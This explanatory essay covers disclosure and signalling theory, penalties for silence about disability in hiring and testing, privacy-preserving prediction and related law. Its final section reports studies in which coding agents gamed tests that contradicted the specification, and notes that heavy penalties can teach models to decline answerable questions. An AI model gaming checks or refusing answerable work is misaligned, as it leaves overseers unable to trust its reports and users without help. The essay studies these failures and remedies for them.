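Some evidence takes almost no effort or money to provide, such as a certificate the applicant already has. Suppose applicants' qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each applicant can prove their quality without effort or expense, and an employer scores each silent applicant at the average quality of all silent applicants.

| Round | Qualities of silent applicants | Score for silence | Who gains by speaking |
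|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | Those above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | 25 | Those above 25 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | Those above 12.5 |

After three rounds, only applicants below 12.5 are still silent, and their average is 6.25. Each further round of this process, called unravelling, halves that average again, until the evaluator treats silence as proof of the worst quality.

A careful evaluator can reach the same conclusion without going through the rounds. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague but cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by promising at least three. For the same reason, buyers can take a promise of "at least six" to mean exactly six.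 The result holds even for a single seller who will never meet the buyers again.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a short proof of a similar result. A seller can always reveal everything, so no seller will choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full truth would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so they cannot be too high either, and silence gains the seller nothing. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

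The argument holds only under demanding conditions. The seller must have the information, the buyer must know this, and the claim must be easy to make and to check. Grossman contrasts a claim about the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world.

The argument also applies to anything the evaluator regards as good news, whether or not it matters for the job. If employers prefer applicants without a disability, those applicants benefit from saying they don't have one, and employers become more likely to infer a disability when others don't answer.

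### Innocent reasons for silence

Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the seller is hiding something, and left open the case where the buyer can't. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has any news to report. Silence may then mean bad news or no news, so investors judge it less harshly.

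Suppose a quarter of the applicants in the earlier example cannot prove their quality, perhaps because a former employer has closed, and the qualities of this group are also spread evenly from 0 to 100. Unravelling now stops at a quality of about 33. Out of every 100 applicants, 25 have no proof, and their average quality is 50. Another 25 have proof but stay silent because their quality is below 33, and their average is about 17. The average for all 50 silent applicants is about 33, so an applicant with a quality of 34 gains by speaking and one with a quality of 32 does not.

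If u is the share of applicants who cannot speak, the cut-off in this example is

100 × √u / (1 + √u)

Even if only 1% cannot speak, the cut-off is 9 instead of zero. But people with an innocent reason for silence are still penalised because others conceal information. An applicant who has a quality of 80 but cannot prove it gets a score of 33.

Silence does even more damage when the evaluator can tell who had something to disclose. Dye's later model in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that the cut-off for disclosure falls as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. By the same reasoning, a blank field does more harm if the software records that the applicant saw the question and skipped it.

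Silence is also less suspicious when space is limited. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. An employer who asks for three achievements should therefore assume that a fourth would have been no more impressive, but has no reason to suspect that the applicant is hiding something bad.

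People may also be less suspicious than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which a sender with private information could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what had been withheld. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and the senders withheld information accordingly.

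A recruiter who rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed resembles a receiver without feedback. But a hiring model's training data, drawn from thousands of past cases, may link blank fields to outcomes, so the model could penalise silence more than a person would. An experiment could test this by giving the same incomplete applications to recruiters and to the model.

### Declining to answer a question about disability

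Suppose one applicant in five is disabled, and an employer asks everyone about disability but lets them decline to answer. Among disabled applicants, 60% decline, compared with 10% of the others. Everyone who answers tells the truth. Out of every 100 applicants:

| Answer | Disabled | Not disabled | Share disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Declines | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| No | 0 | 72 | 0% |

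If an evaluator deducts d points for a disability, scaled by the probability that a person has one, it will deduct 0.6d when silence implies a probability of 0.6. If d is 5, a person who declines to answer loses 3 points, even though the evaluator has no rule about silence.

The deduction depends on how many non-disabled applicants also decline:

| Non-disabled applicants who decline | Share of silent applicants who are disabled | Deduction for silence if d = 5 |
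|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 4.7 |
| 10% | 60% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 23% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 13% | 0.7 |

Silence is safer when many applicants choose it. If every non-disabled applicant declined to answer, the disabled share of silent applicants would be below the 20% in the whole pool, because some disabled applicants would have answered "yes".

But this protection is fragile, because a non-disabled applicant can avoid the deduction altogether by answering "no". Each of them therefore has a reason to answer, even though their silence protects the others. If most of them do answer, silence lowers an applicant's score almost as much as disclosing a disability. Anyone who stays silent for privacy, or to protect others, then has to accept a lower score.

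In this model, an evaluator can never penalise silence more than disclosure, since it can be at most 100% sure that a silent candidate has a disability. But in Kamruzzaman and Kim's experiment, GPT-4o-mini selected the candidate who declined to answer even less often than the one who disclosed a disability, so something besides a guess about disability must have contributed. GPT-4o-mini may have associated refusing to answer with being evasive or difficult, but the experiment did not test that.

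### Where the deduction for disability comes from

One possible source of the penalty is statistical discrimination, in which an evaluator uses a visible characteristic as a proxy for a hidden one that matters. Fang and Moro (2010) explain in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* that this requires no hostility towards the group being judged. They contrast it with taste-based discrimination, a theory associated with Gary Becker, in which the employer has a preference against the group itself.

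Fang and Moro trace the idea to two economists, Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow, whose theories differ. In Phelps's version, an employer combines an applicant's test score with the average for the applicant's group:

estimated skill = w × test score + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w is the variance of skill divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test's errors. As the test becomes less precise, w falls from near 1 towards zero, and the estimate moves from the test score towards the group average.

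Suppose w is 0.5 and two applicants both score 70. If the first applicant's group averages 50, the employer estimates that applicant's skill at 60. If the second applicant's group averages 40, the estimate is 55, which is 5 points lower because of other people's results.

If a test measures one group less precisely than another, it can also put that group's strong candidates at a disadvantage and help its weak ones, even when both groups have the same average skill. Suppose both groups average 50, but the weight on the score, w, is 0.5 for one and 0.25 for the other. A score of 70 leads to an estimate of 60 in the first group and 55 in the second. A score of 30 leads to estimates of 40 and 45.

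Employers mostly hire the top candidates, so the strong candidates' loss matters more. Fang and Moro describe a model by Cornell and Welch in which employers receive more information about one group than the other. As the number of applicants per job grows, the probability that the group employers know more about fills every job approaches one. Speech recognition that often mistranscribes deaf applicants could put them at this kind of disadvantage even if the employer had no opinion about deafness.

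Phelps assumes that groups already differ. In the theory that began with Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination* (1971), employers' beliefs can create the difference. Workers pay to acquire skills, and employers pay to find out who has them. If employers expect few members of a group to be skilled, they offer the group less for skilled work. Fewer members then find training worthwhile, which makes the employers' belief true.

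Spence's model has a similar trap. Employers could require 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women of equal ability. After paying for their education, productive men would keep 1.45 and productive women 1.05. Both requirements would still separate productive workers from unproductive ones, so nothing in the employers' experience would lead them to change either.

### What a request for captions reveals

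Captions are more useful to people who have difficulty hearing, so requesting them is fairly good evidence of that difficulty. It is evidence about accounting skill only if people who need captions tend to be better or worse accountants, and there is no obvious reason why they would be. Spence notes more generally that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs but not for others.

Other requests do carry relevant information. Students who used every hint on one question in the ASSISTments tutor did much worse on the next, so a hint request is some evidence about skill. A clarifying question can even be good news. Someone who understands a task can spot a missing detail more easily than someone who doesn't, so a precise question meets Spence's condition that a signal be easier for able people to send. A vague request for "more context" is about equally easy for everyone, so it reveals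 little.

A learned evaluator may still penalise a request for captions if it was trained on biased decisions. Suppose an employer's recruiters interviewed 15% of hearing applicants but only 5% of equally skilled applicants who asked for captions. A model trained to predict who got an interview would learn that asking for captions cuts the chance of one by two thirds. That would accurately predict the recruiters' decisions, but it would be wrong as a measure of accounting skill, because the two groups were equally skilled.

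If the model screens out almost everyone who asks for captions, the employer gets almost no records of how well they do the job, so the error could last indefinitely. Spence describes the same problem with human employers, whose beliefs may drive a group out of a job market and so keep the employers from getting the experience that would correct those beliefs.

### Accurate inference, mistaken inference and dislike

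An evaluator may penalise a group because its members really do perform worse on average, because the evaluator wrongly believes that they do, or because the evaluator dislikes them. These explanations make different predictions about what would reduce the penalty:

| Explanation | Better evidence of the applicant's own skill | Correct information about the group's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate inference | Penalty shrinks | Little change |
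| Mistaken inference | Penalty shrinks | Penalty shrinks |
| Dislike | Penalty remains | Penalty remains |

An experiment could add a verified score from an accounting test to half of the applications. With w at 0.5, a 10-point difference between group averages, real or imagined, produces a 5-point penalty. If the new test raised w to 0.9, the penalty would fall to 1 point. A penalty based on dislike would not change. However, an employer worried about the cost of an accommodation, rather than about skill, would also keep penalising the applicant, so a persistent penalty would not prove dislike.

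A second experiment could tell a random half of the employers how disabled and non-disabled people perform in the job. If their treatment of disabled applicants improved, mistaken beliefs probably contributed. If it didn't, the employers might dislike disabled applicants, might already have had accurate beliefs, or might not have trusted the information.

To test whether a belief is accurate, researchers also need to measure the performance of people the employer would normally reject. They could ask the employer to hire some applicants at random, or have examiners grade work samples without knowing who produced them. Comparing only the people already hired is misleading. If the employer held disabled applicants to a higher standard, those it hired would outperform their colleagues even if both groups of applicants were equally skilled.

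Most callback experiments can't make these distinctions because they record only whether the employer replied. Using a job that the disability should not affect, as in the American accounting experiment, helps a little because accurate inference about skill is then a less likely explanation.

The most useful test for silence is to compare an applicant who declined to answer a question with one who was never asked it. The evaluator lacks the answer in both cases, so a lower score for the first applicant would mean that the penalty comes from the choice to stay silent. The size of the penalty should depend on what the evaluator has learned to associate with people who make that choice.

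An AI system can reproduce the dislikes of the people whose decisions it learned from without disliking anyone itself. To test for this, developers could train one copy of a model on recruiters' past hiring decisions and another on blind-graded work samples. If only the first copy penalised requests for captions, the penalty probably came from the recruiters. Supervisors' ratings would be a worse comparison than blind grades because supervisors might share the recruiters' bias.

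### Why accuracy does not settle fairness

An inference can be right on average and still be wrong about many individuals. In the disability question example, 8 of the 20 silent applicants have no disability, yet they each get the same deduction as the other 12. Even for the disabled applicants, the deduction reflects at best an average for disabled people, so it is wrong for anyone better than that average.

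Employers' beliefs about a group may also be accurate because of earlier discrimination. In Arrow's theory, employers are right that fewer members of the group have the skill, but only because their expectation made the skill less worth acquiring. If accuracy justified their behaviour, they would be justified in continuing to cause the difference.

A further objection is that an evaluator can infer information that people did not consent to share. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) describes a health insurer that invites customers to share data from a fitness app. People who wear smartwatches tend to exercise more, so the insurer could conclude that customers who decline are less fit and charge them more. In tests of models without safeguards, Leemann and colleagues found that people who withheld data could get predictions almost 20% worse than the rest of their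 data justified.

Lawmakers sometimes forbid accurate inferences for such reasons. Leemann and colleagues note that American health insurers may set premiums using only location, age, tobacco use, plan type and whether the policy covers dependants. Fitness probably predicts costs too, but insurers may not use it to set premiums.

Ignoring accurate information does harm, which may fall on other people. If an insurer cannot charge unfit customers more, fitter ones may pay part of their costs. An employer who ignores real evidence about a skill may hire someone who cannot do the job. This is a serious argument for considering relevant evidence, such as heavy use of hints in a test of independent problem-solving, but a weak one for penalising a request for captions, which has no known connection to accounting skill.

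### How far the theory applies to AI systems

A rater who reads "I'm not entirely sure" in a chatbot's reply may infer incompetence, much as an employer may draw a conclusion from a blank field on an application. The inference is reasonable if replies that express doubt are wrong more often. Spence's condition suggests that a confident tone is good evidence of competence when less competent models lose more by using it. Under binary grading, a confident wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, so a model that is usually wrong can sound as sure as one that is usually right without losing points.

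A penalty for errors makes a model's willingness to answer a useful signal of its reliability, provided that models can estimate their chances of being right and respond to the penalty. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the expected penalty for answering is 0.3 points for a model with a 90% chance of being right and 1.5 points for a model with a 50% chance.

The unravelling argument applies less well to language models. Grossman's sellers cannot lie, so everyone who speaks has proved their quality, and it makes sense to rank silent sellers below them. Language models can give false answers, and a reward model without an answer key often fails to detect them. Some of the models that answer are therefore bluffing, and an evaluator has no good reason to rank an honest "I don't know" below a bluff.

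The biggest difference is that a low score keeps an applicant off a shortlist, while in training it changes the model itself. This can happen without the model understanding or anticipating the evaluator's inference, whereas applicants who keep quiet about a disability usually do so because of how an employer might react.

Spence's employers also keep observing how their new workers perform, and revise their beliefs when the results contradict them. If less productive workers began to acquire the signal too, employers would find that the average productivity of workers with it had fallen, and would offer them lower wages. Employers could still go on requiring a signal that no longer distinguished between workers, because once everyone had it, there would be no workers without it whose performance could correct the employers' beliefs. A reward model, by contrast, usually stays fixed while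 the language model trains. It can go on rewarding a confident tone long after training has made right and wrong answers sound equally sure, until the developers retrain it on new comparisons.

Privacy is another difference. A developer can fairly investigate why a model abstained, for instance by asking the same question many times or examining the model's internal activity. Investigating why an applicant declined to answer a question about disability would defeat the purpose of letting people decline.

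## Can people be protected when they disclose, decline or ask?

People can be partly protected. Developers can build a model that ignores whether someone declined to share data. A testing company can leave extra time off the score report, and an employer can keep answers about disability away from its recruiters. Lawmakers can forbid penalties and require an alternative assessment. Each of these measures blocks one source of the penalty but shifts a burden onto someone.

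| Design | What the evaluator sees | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the choice | Shared data, with no conclusions drawn from silence | The evaluator, whose predictions become less accurate | No protection for people who disclose something unfavourable |
| Hide the request | The result, with no note of the help received | Other applicants, if the help raises scores too much | The evaluator may guess |
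| Separate the files | The application, while another office holds the sensitive answer | The employer, which keeps two sets of records | Leaks, and models trained on both files |
| Forbid penalties and offer another route | The request itself | The employer, which pays for the route | A single applicant can rarely prove a penalty |

### Using shared data without judging silence

Under Protected User Consent, a rule proposed by Leemann and colleagues, a model may use the data a person shares but may not infer anything from a refusal. Call the required information b, the optional item z and the outcome Y. With the usual squared-error measure, the best model that follows the rule predicts:

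- E[Y | b, z, shared] for someone who shares z
- E[Y | b] for someone who declines

The second expression is the average outcome for everyone with the same required information, whether or not they shared z. A conventional model would instead use the average for only those who declined, and so treat refusal as evidence.

The formal condition requires that the prediction for someone who declines depend only on b, and that the model's average error on people who decline be no smaller than that of the best b-only model for the whole population. A smaller error would mean the model had learned something about these people that they never agreed to reveal. Leemann and colleagues prove that no model meeting this condition has a lower expected error than the one above.

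Suppose a health insurer has three customers in the same state and on the same plan. Two disclose their fitness scores and cost $3,000 and $5,000 to treat. The third declines to, and costs $64,000. A conventional model would predict $64,000 for the next such customer who declines. Protected User Consent predicts the average of all three, $24,000.

To train such a model, the developer copies each record that contains a fitness score, deletes the score from the copy and keeps the cost. The model is then trained on three records without a score, with costs of $3,000, $5,000 and $64,000, and learns to predict their average, $24,000. A record with k optional items has 2^k possible versions, which are too many to list when k is large. The developer can instead draw that record 2^k times as often and delete each item with a probability of one half.

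In this example, if premiums equalled predicted costs, the insurer would collect $32,000 from the three customers and pay out $72,000. It would have to absorb the loss or charge everyone more. The rule guarantees that predictions are at least as accurate as those of the best model without fitness data, but it doesn't guarantee that premiums cover the claims.

In one set of tests, simulated users shared an item only when it improved their outcome. The table shows the share of wrong predictions.

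| Prediction | Optional item | Required data only | Protected User Consent | Conventional model with all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Glucose level | 29.3% | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Reoffending | Number of earlier offences | 42.9% | 40.9% | 36.7% |
| Income above $50,000 | Education | 16.1% | 15.9% | 14.9% |

The protected model gained between about a tenth and a half of the accuracy that unrestricted use of the data would have added. It also prevents unravelling, because the prediction for people who don't disclose stays at the average for everyone, however many people disclose favourable information.

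The new training method also removed the disadvantage of almost 20% that Leemann and colleagues had found for people who withheld data. Income predictions for these people were now 1.2% above what their other data justified. For most of the datasets, the researchers used a formula to choose whose answers to delete, so the results don't show how the method would perform when real people choose what to withhold.

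The rule protects people who decline to answer but doesn't protect those who disclose. In the earlier example of a disability question, applicants lost 5 points for disclosing a disability and 3 for not answering. Under Protected User Consent, they would lose 1 point for not answering, because 20% of all applicants were disabled. Those who answered "yes" would still lose all 5. The rule therefore suits information that an evaluator may legitimately use, which usually doesn't include disability in hiring.

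The method also assumes that people share true information. A customer who lent a fitness tracker to a marathon runner would get a lower premium, so the insurer would need some way to check the data. The rule doesn't stop a model from predicting fitness from age or address, since it restricts only what the model infers from a person's refusal to share data.

### Showing people what sharing would change

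People can choose more sensibly whether to share personal data if they know what they would gain. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) introduces systems that show people the estimated gain in accuracy before they answer a request for data. The systems ask for more data only if it improves the expected accuracy for the group supplying it. People who opt out get predictions at least as accurate, on average for their group, as those of a generic model that uses no personal data.

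In one example with 101 people, a generic model misclassifies 25 young women and 25 older men. A model that uses sex and age classifies those 50 people correctly but misclassifies 24 older women. Both models are correct for the 27 young men. If the older women and young men opt out while the others share their data, everyone gets a correct prediction.

One of the researchers' systems uses HIV status, age and other data to predict deaths in intensive care. HIV-positive patients aged 30 or over learn that giving their age would reduce the error rate by an estimated 21.5%. Those under 30 would gain nothing, so the system does not offer them that option.

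On all six clinical tasks in the study, the systems that combined several models had the lowest overall error. In the sleep apnoea task, letting people opt out reduced the error rate only from 29.1% to 28.9%. Using several models reduced it further to 24.1%, so most of the improvement came from better modelling rather than from letting people opt out. In one task, a group still did worse by sharing.

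Joren and colleagues reject filling in a withheld answer with a guess because it can leave people worse off than the generic model would. In one cardiology task, a wrong guess could raise a group's error rate by up to 4.6 percentage points.

These guarantees concern accuracy, which is what most patients want from a diagnosis. A job applicant wants the job, and a more accurate prediction may make them less likely to get it. Applicants may also gain by lying, whereas a patient who lies usually gets a worse prediction. Joren and colleagues exclude tasks in which some people prefer an inaccurate prediction, such as estimating the risk of organ failure for a transplant. The researchers have not yet tested whether people understand the estimated gains.

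### Test scores that revealed extra time

American admissions tests used to flag scores that disabled people had earned with extra time. Mark Breimhorst, who has no hands, needed extra time and a special computer for the GMAT, a business school test. The schools he applied to rejected him, and he sued the Educational Testing Service (ETS) in 1999, according to Education Week's *Special Education* (2002).

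ETS agreed in 2001 to stop marking scores on the GMAT and several other tests. The College Board, which owns the SAT, agreed to let a panel of experts examine its practice. In July 2002, it promised to stop marking scores in October 2003, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Breimhorst v. Educational Testing Service*.

The panel's majority explained its reasons in *The Flagging Test Scores of Individuals with Disabilities* (Gregg, Mather and colleagues, 2002). The College Board said that the SAT did not measure speed. If so, a slow reader's score under the normal time limit partly reflects speed, which the test was not meant to measure.

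Students with disabilities who took the SAT first with normal time and later with extra time gained 45 points on the verbal section and 38 on mathematics. Other students, who took it twice with normal time, gained 13 and 12. Extra time therefore appears to have added about 32 and 26 points. A separate study estimated that longer limits would give ordinary candidates 5 to 10 points on the verbal section and 20 on mathematics. The two studies used different methods, but together they make a strong case that disabled students benefit more on the verbal section and a weaker case for mathematics.

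Judging by the figures, another remedy may be to give everyone more time on tests that do not measure speed. Fewer people would then need to ask for extra time, and having it would no longer reveal who had a disability, though the exam would take longer.

The main argument for the mark was that colleges needed to know whether the scores predicted grades differently. Among students with learning disabilities who had extra time, SAT scores overestimated men's first-year college grades by 0.21 standard deviations and women's by 0.02. Gregg and colleagues point out that African American men's scores overestimated their grades by 0.22, yet nobody marked those scores. This is a good argument against singling out one group, but it doesn't show that scores with and without extra time mean the same thing.

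The overestimate disappeared when researchers combined test scores with school grades, which colleges also see. Laitusis, Mandinach and Camara (2002), in *Predictive Validity of SAT I Reasoning Test for Test-Takers with Learning Disabilities*, found that the combination predicted men's college grades accurately and underestimated women's, although the sample was small.

### The longer dispute over the LSAT

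The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) continued to mark some scores on its test, the LSAT. California's Department of Fair Employment and Housing (DFEH) sued, saying LSAC had told law schools that the marked scores "did not have the same meaning" as others. The US Justice Department joined the case.

The 2014 settlement, the Justice Department's *Consent Decree*, permanently ended the marks. LSAC also agreed to grant most accommodations that candidates had already been approved for on another admissions test, up to double time, if they confirmed that they still needed them. LSAC denied breaking the law but paid $7.73 million in penalties and damages. A federal court later held LSAC in contempt for violating the settlement and extended it by two years (DFEH, *Federal Court Holds Law School Admission Council in Contempt*, 2018).

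The evidence that extra time changes what a score means is stronger for the LSAT than for the SAT. TaxProf Blog reports that LSAT candidates with extra time score about four to five points higher than those without accommodations, and that their scores tend to overestimate how well they will do at law school. Scores obtained with most other accommodations, such as large print, do not show this overestimate.

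This could be because extra time gives candidates too much help or because law schools give them too little. A later LSAC study, quoted in *LSAC Reports on Accommodated Test-taking*, found that these candidates' undergraduate grades also overestimated their first-year law grades. Extra time on the LSAT cannot explain that, although extra time on college exams might. A better test would compare students who had extra time on both the admissions test and their later exams. The SAT panel noted in 2002 that nobody had made this comparison.

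It is also unclear how much the mark hurt applicants. Gregg and colleagues cite findings that colleges admitted fewer students with marked SAT scores than expected. But an older LSAC study, *Test Takers with Disabilities*, found that law schools admitted applicants with marked scores at the rate their scores and grades predicted. The mark may still have done harm by stopping other people from asking for extra time.

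Critics feared that no longer marking SAT scores earned with extra time would encourage false claims. One warned in the Los Angeles Times' *Extra Time Given for SAT Testing Will No Longer Be Noted* (2002) that many young people could get a diagnosis "for a fee". An SAT administrator at a private school told The Harvard Crimson that unmarked scores would give some students an unfair advantage. A Harvard admissions official replied that students rarely scored much better without the usual time limit.

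Requests increased when LSAC stopped marking scores. LSAC's *Accommodated Test-Taker Trends and Performance for the June 2012 Through February 2017* shows that they rose from 1,581 in 2012–13 to 3,789 in 2016–17, while approvals rose from 729 to 3,000. More people with a real need may have come forward, more people may have made weak claims, or both. The settlement also made approval easier, so the increase does not show the effect of removing the mark alone.

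Demanding more proof would deter some false claims, but it would also exclude people who can't afford an assessment. Accepting an earlier approval reduces the cost for candidates who already have one, though it doesn't help people who were never diagnosed.

### When evaluators guess what they can't see

Hiding information can hurt people who would have benefited from revealing it. The best-known evidence comes from "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a record, and an employer deducts 10 points from anyone who has one. If the employer can't see records and relies on group averages, everyone in the first group loses 3 points and everyone in the second loses 1. People with records gain, but people without records lose, especially in the first group.

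Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards. This fits the theory that employers who could no longer see records assumed Black applicants were more likely to have one.

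The effect on employment is less certain. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, estimated that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points. Burton and Wasser (2024) corrected errors in the laws' dates and found a similar effect in the same survey, but no clear effect in a much larger one.

Recruiters often have fewer clues to a disability than to a criminal record. An employer that could not ask about disability might still become warier of older applicants or people with gaps in their work history. A hiring model could combine many such clues, even if each revealed little alone. Protected User Consent would not prevent this if the clues were in the required data. An unmarked test score gives an admissions officer less evidence of a disability, but an application essay or school record might still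 reveal it.

The objection is therefore strongest where other data predict the hidden trait and the evaluator has a reason to use it. Revealing disability to recruiters is a poor solution, since the field experiments found that disclosure usually reduced callbacks. An employer can instead check whether its decisions disadvantage disabled people, but only if someone knows who is disabled.

### Keeping the answer in a separate file

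US federal contractors used a form designed for this purpose. OFCCP's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026), from the Labor Department office that supervises contractors, describes the system it replaced. Rules adopted in 2013 required contractors with affirmative action programmes to ask applicants about disability before making an offer, and to ask employees every five years. The form, CC-305, offered the same three answers that Kamruzzaman and Kim later gave to language models: yes, no, and "I do not want to answer".

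Answering was voluntary. The contractor had to keep the answers confidential and store them in a data analysis file, away from anyone making decisions about hiring or promotion. It used them to compare its workforce with a goal of 7% disabled employees in each job group. The contractor could miss the goal without committing a violation, but it had to analyse the figures and act on any shortfall.

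Keeping the answers in a separate file makes false claims less attractive, because a recruiter who never sees a "yes" cannot reward it. But this works only if the software enforces the separation. A company that trained a hiring model on every field in its personnel system would defeat the purpose of the separate file, even if no recruiter opened it.

The figures also depend on whether people are willing to answer. In the earlier example, only 8 of the 20 disabled applicants said "yes", so the form would have recorded 8% instead of 20%. One disabled person who supported abolishing the requirement told the Labor Department that many people with less obvious disabilities did not disclose them, partly because of stigma, and that companies treated the exercise as box-ticking.

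The government renewed the form on 16 July 2026 and abolished the requirement five weeks later. The change took effect on 21 September 2026, according to *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability* (Goldstein, 2026). DirectEmployers (2026) reports that 94% of 612 unique public comments had opposed the proposal.

OFCCP bases its decision on the wording of the ADA, which forbids employers to ask applicants whether they are disabled. In its view, the ban covers voluntary questions too. Opponents replied that the EEOC, which enforces the ADA in employment, had long accepted such questions for affirmative action. A federal appeals court had also upheld the 2013 rules, but it relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court has since overturned.

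The argument based on the wording is strong for questions asked before a job offer, but abolishing the form leaves a gap in the evidence. The National Organization on Disability's *What Employers Need to Know* (2026) describes the abolished requirements as key tools for measuring disability employment. Contractors may still ask if they judge it lawful, but they can no longer cite a federal requirement as a defence.

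OFCCP suggests measures that don't depend on knowing who is disabled, such as removing inessential job requirements, making hiring software work with screen readers and telling every applicant how to request an accommodation. These could remove barriers, but they would not show whether a hiring model still rejected disabled applicants more often.

### Forbidding penalties and offering another route

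Some requests can't be hidden, because somebody has to provide the captions or rearrange the interview. The ADA requires employers to accommodate people during the application process, and bars employers from interfering with people's rights under the Act or retaliating against them for using those rights. Courts generally treat a good-faith request for an accommodation as protected. An employer may ask limited questions to deal with the request, even before making a job offer.

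Applicants rarely have the evidence to prove a violation. In Quebec's first experiment, about 93 of every 100 wheelchair users who disclosed their disability got no interview. About 86 would have got none anyway, judging by the results for applicants who mentioned no disability. If disclosure never helped anyone, it caused only about one in 13 of the rejections, and no rejected applicant could tell whether theirs was one of them. The lawsuits against software vendors face a similar difficulty. Investigators need figures for many applicants, and contractors no longer have to collect them.

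Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. An employer may have to offer an accommodation when it uses a tool that could disadvantage some disabled applicants, such as one that measures reaction time. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years, which should make violations easier to prove.

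Separate rules that California's privacy agency completed in September 2025 give people a right to opt out of some automated decisions, including in hiring. Businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. State law also forbids them to retaliate against applicants who use their privacy rights. However, an employer can refuse an opt-out if applicants can appeal to a person with the power to change the decision, or if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and the tool works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

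The EU's AI Act classifies hiring tools as high-risk. It requires human oversight of them and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but no general right to be assessed another way. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring tools until December 2027 at the latest.

An alternative to automated assessment protects people only if choosing it doesn't count against them. D.K., the Deaf applicant in the Intuit complaint, was afraid to ask to skip the video interview. If recruiters can see who avoided the software, they may draw the same conclusions that admissions officers drew from marked scores. An employer can reduce this risk by reporting both kinds of assessment in the same format and leaving out why the applicant chose one over the other.

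Opening human assessment to everyone would remove the need to prove a disability, and with it the reason to falsely claim one. It would cost more, because people would have to assess more applicants. Choosing it could also count against an applicant if weaker applicants tended to prefer it. An employer could reduce this problem by also sending a random sample of other applicants to human assessors. Being assessed by a person would then reveal less about an applicant, and the employer could use the sample to check whether human assessors gave lower scores than the software did.

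## Can AI systems be rewarded for stopping without being rewarded for evasion?

AI systems can be rewarded for stopping without being rewarded for evasion, up to a point. Models bluff less when they have an approved way to stop, or when training deducts points for errors. But if the penalty is too large, a model can learn to decline everything, and a strict AI judge can teach it to decline questions it could have answered. Evasion is easiest to prevent when someone can check whether the model had a good reason to stop.

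### An approved way to stop

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave coding agents tasks they could not complete honestly. They altered the tests in established coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and told the agents that the specification took priority. An agent could pass only by violating the specification, so every pass counted as cheating.

The agents normally had several attempts at each task, with feedback after each failure. In one variation, they could instead flag the task for a human, which ended the attempt. On a set of altered SWE-bench tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly, so the agents seldom used the flag to avoid ordinary work. However, these models had already finished training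 and the flag earned them nothing, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn if flags earned a reward.

More recent models vary widely in how often they cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven of them on 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. The agents could explain the conflict in a final report. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the conflict in 238 of them. The other five models cheated in 65% to 100% of their attempts.

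The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They then added a note saying that the specification took priority, that the agent should leave the faulty test failing, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. No model cheated in 280 further attempts, and the agents reported the conflict in 279. Because the note both set the priority and gave permission to report, the experiment can't show which mattered more. The note also described the exact problem the agents would meet, which no one can do for unforeseen problems.

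Letting agents report a problem may not prevent cheating if they see cheating succeed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents could report a faulty test. When the instructions did not say what work would be accepted, 6% of the agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 44% did. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

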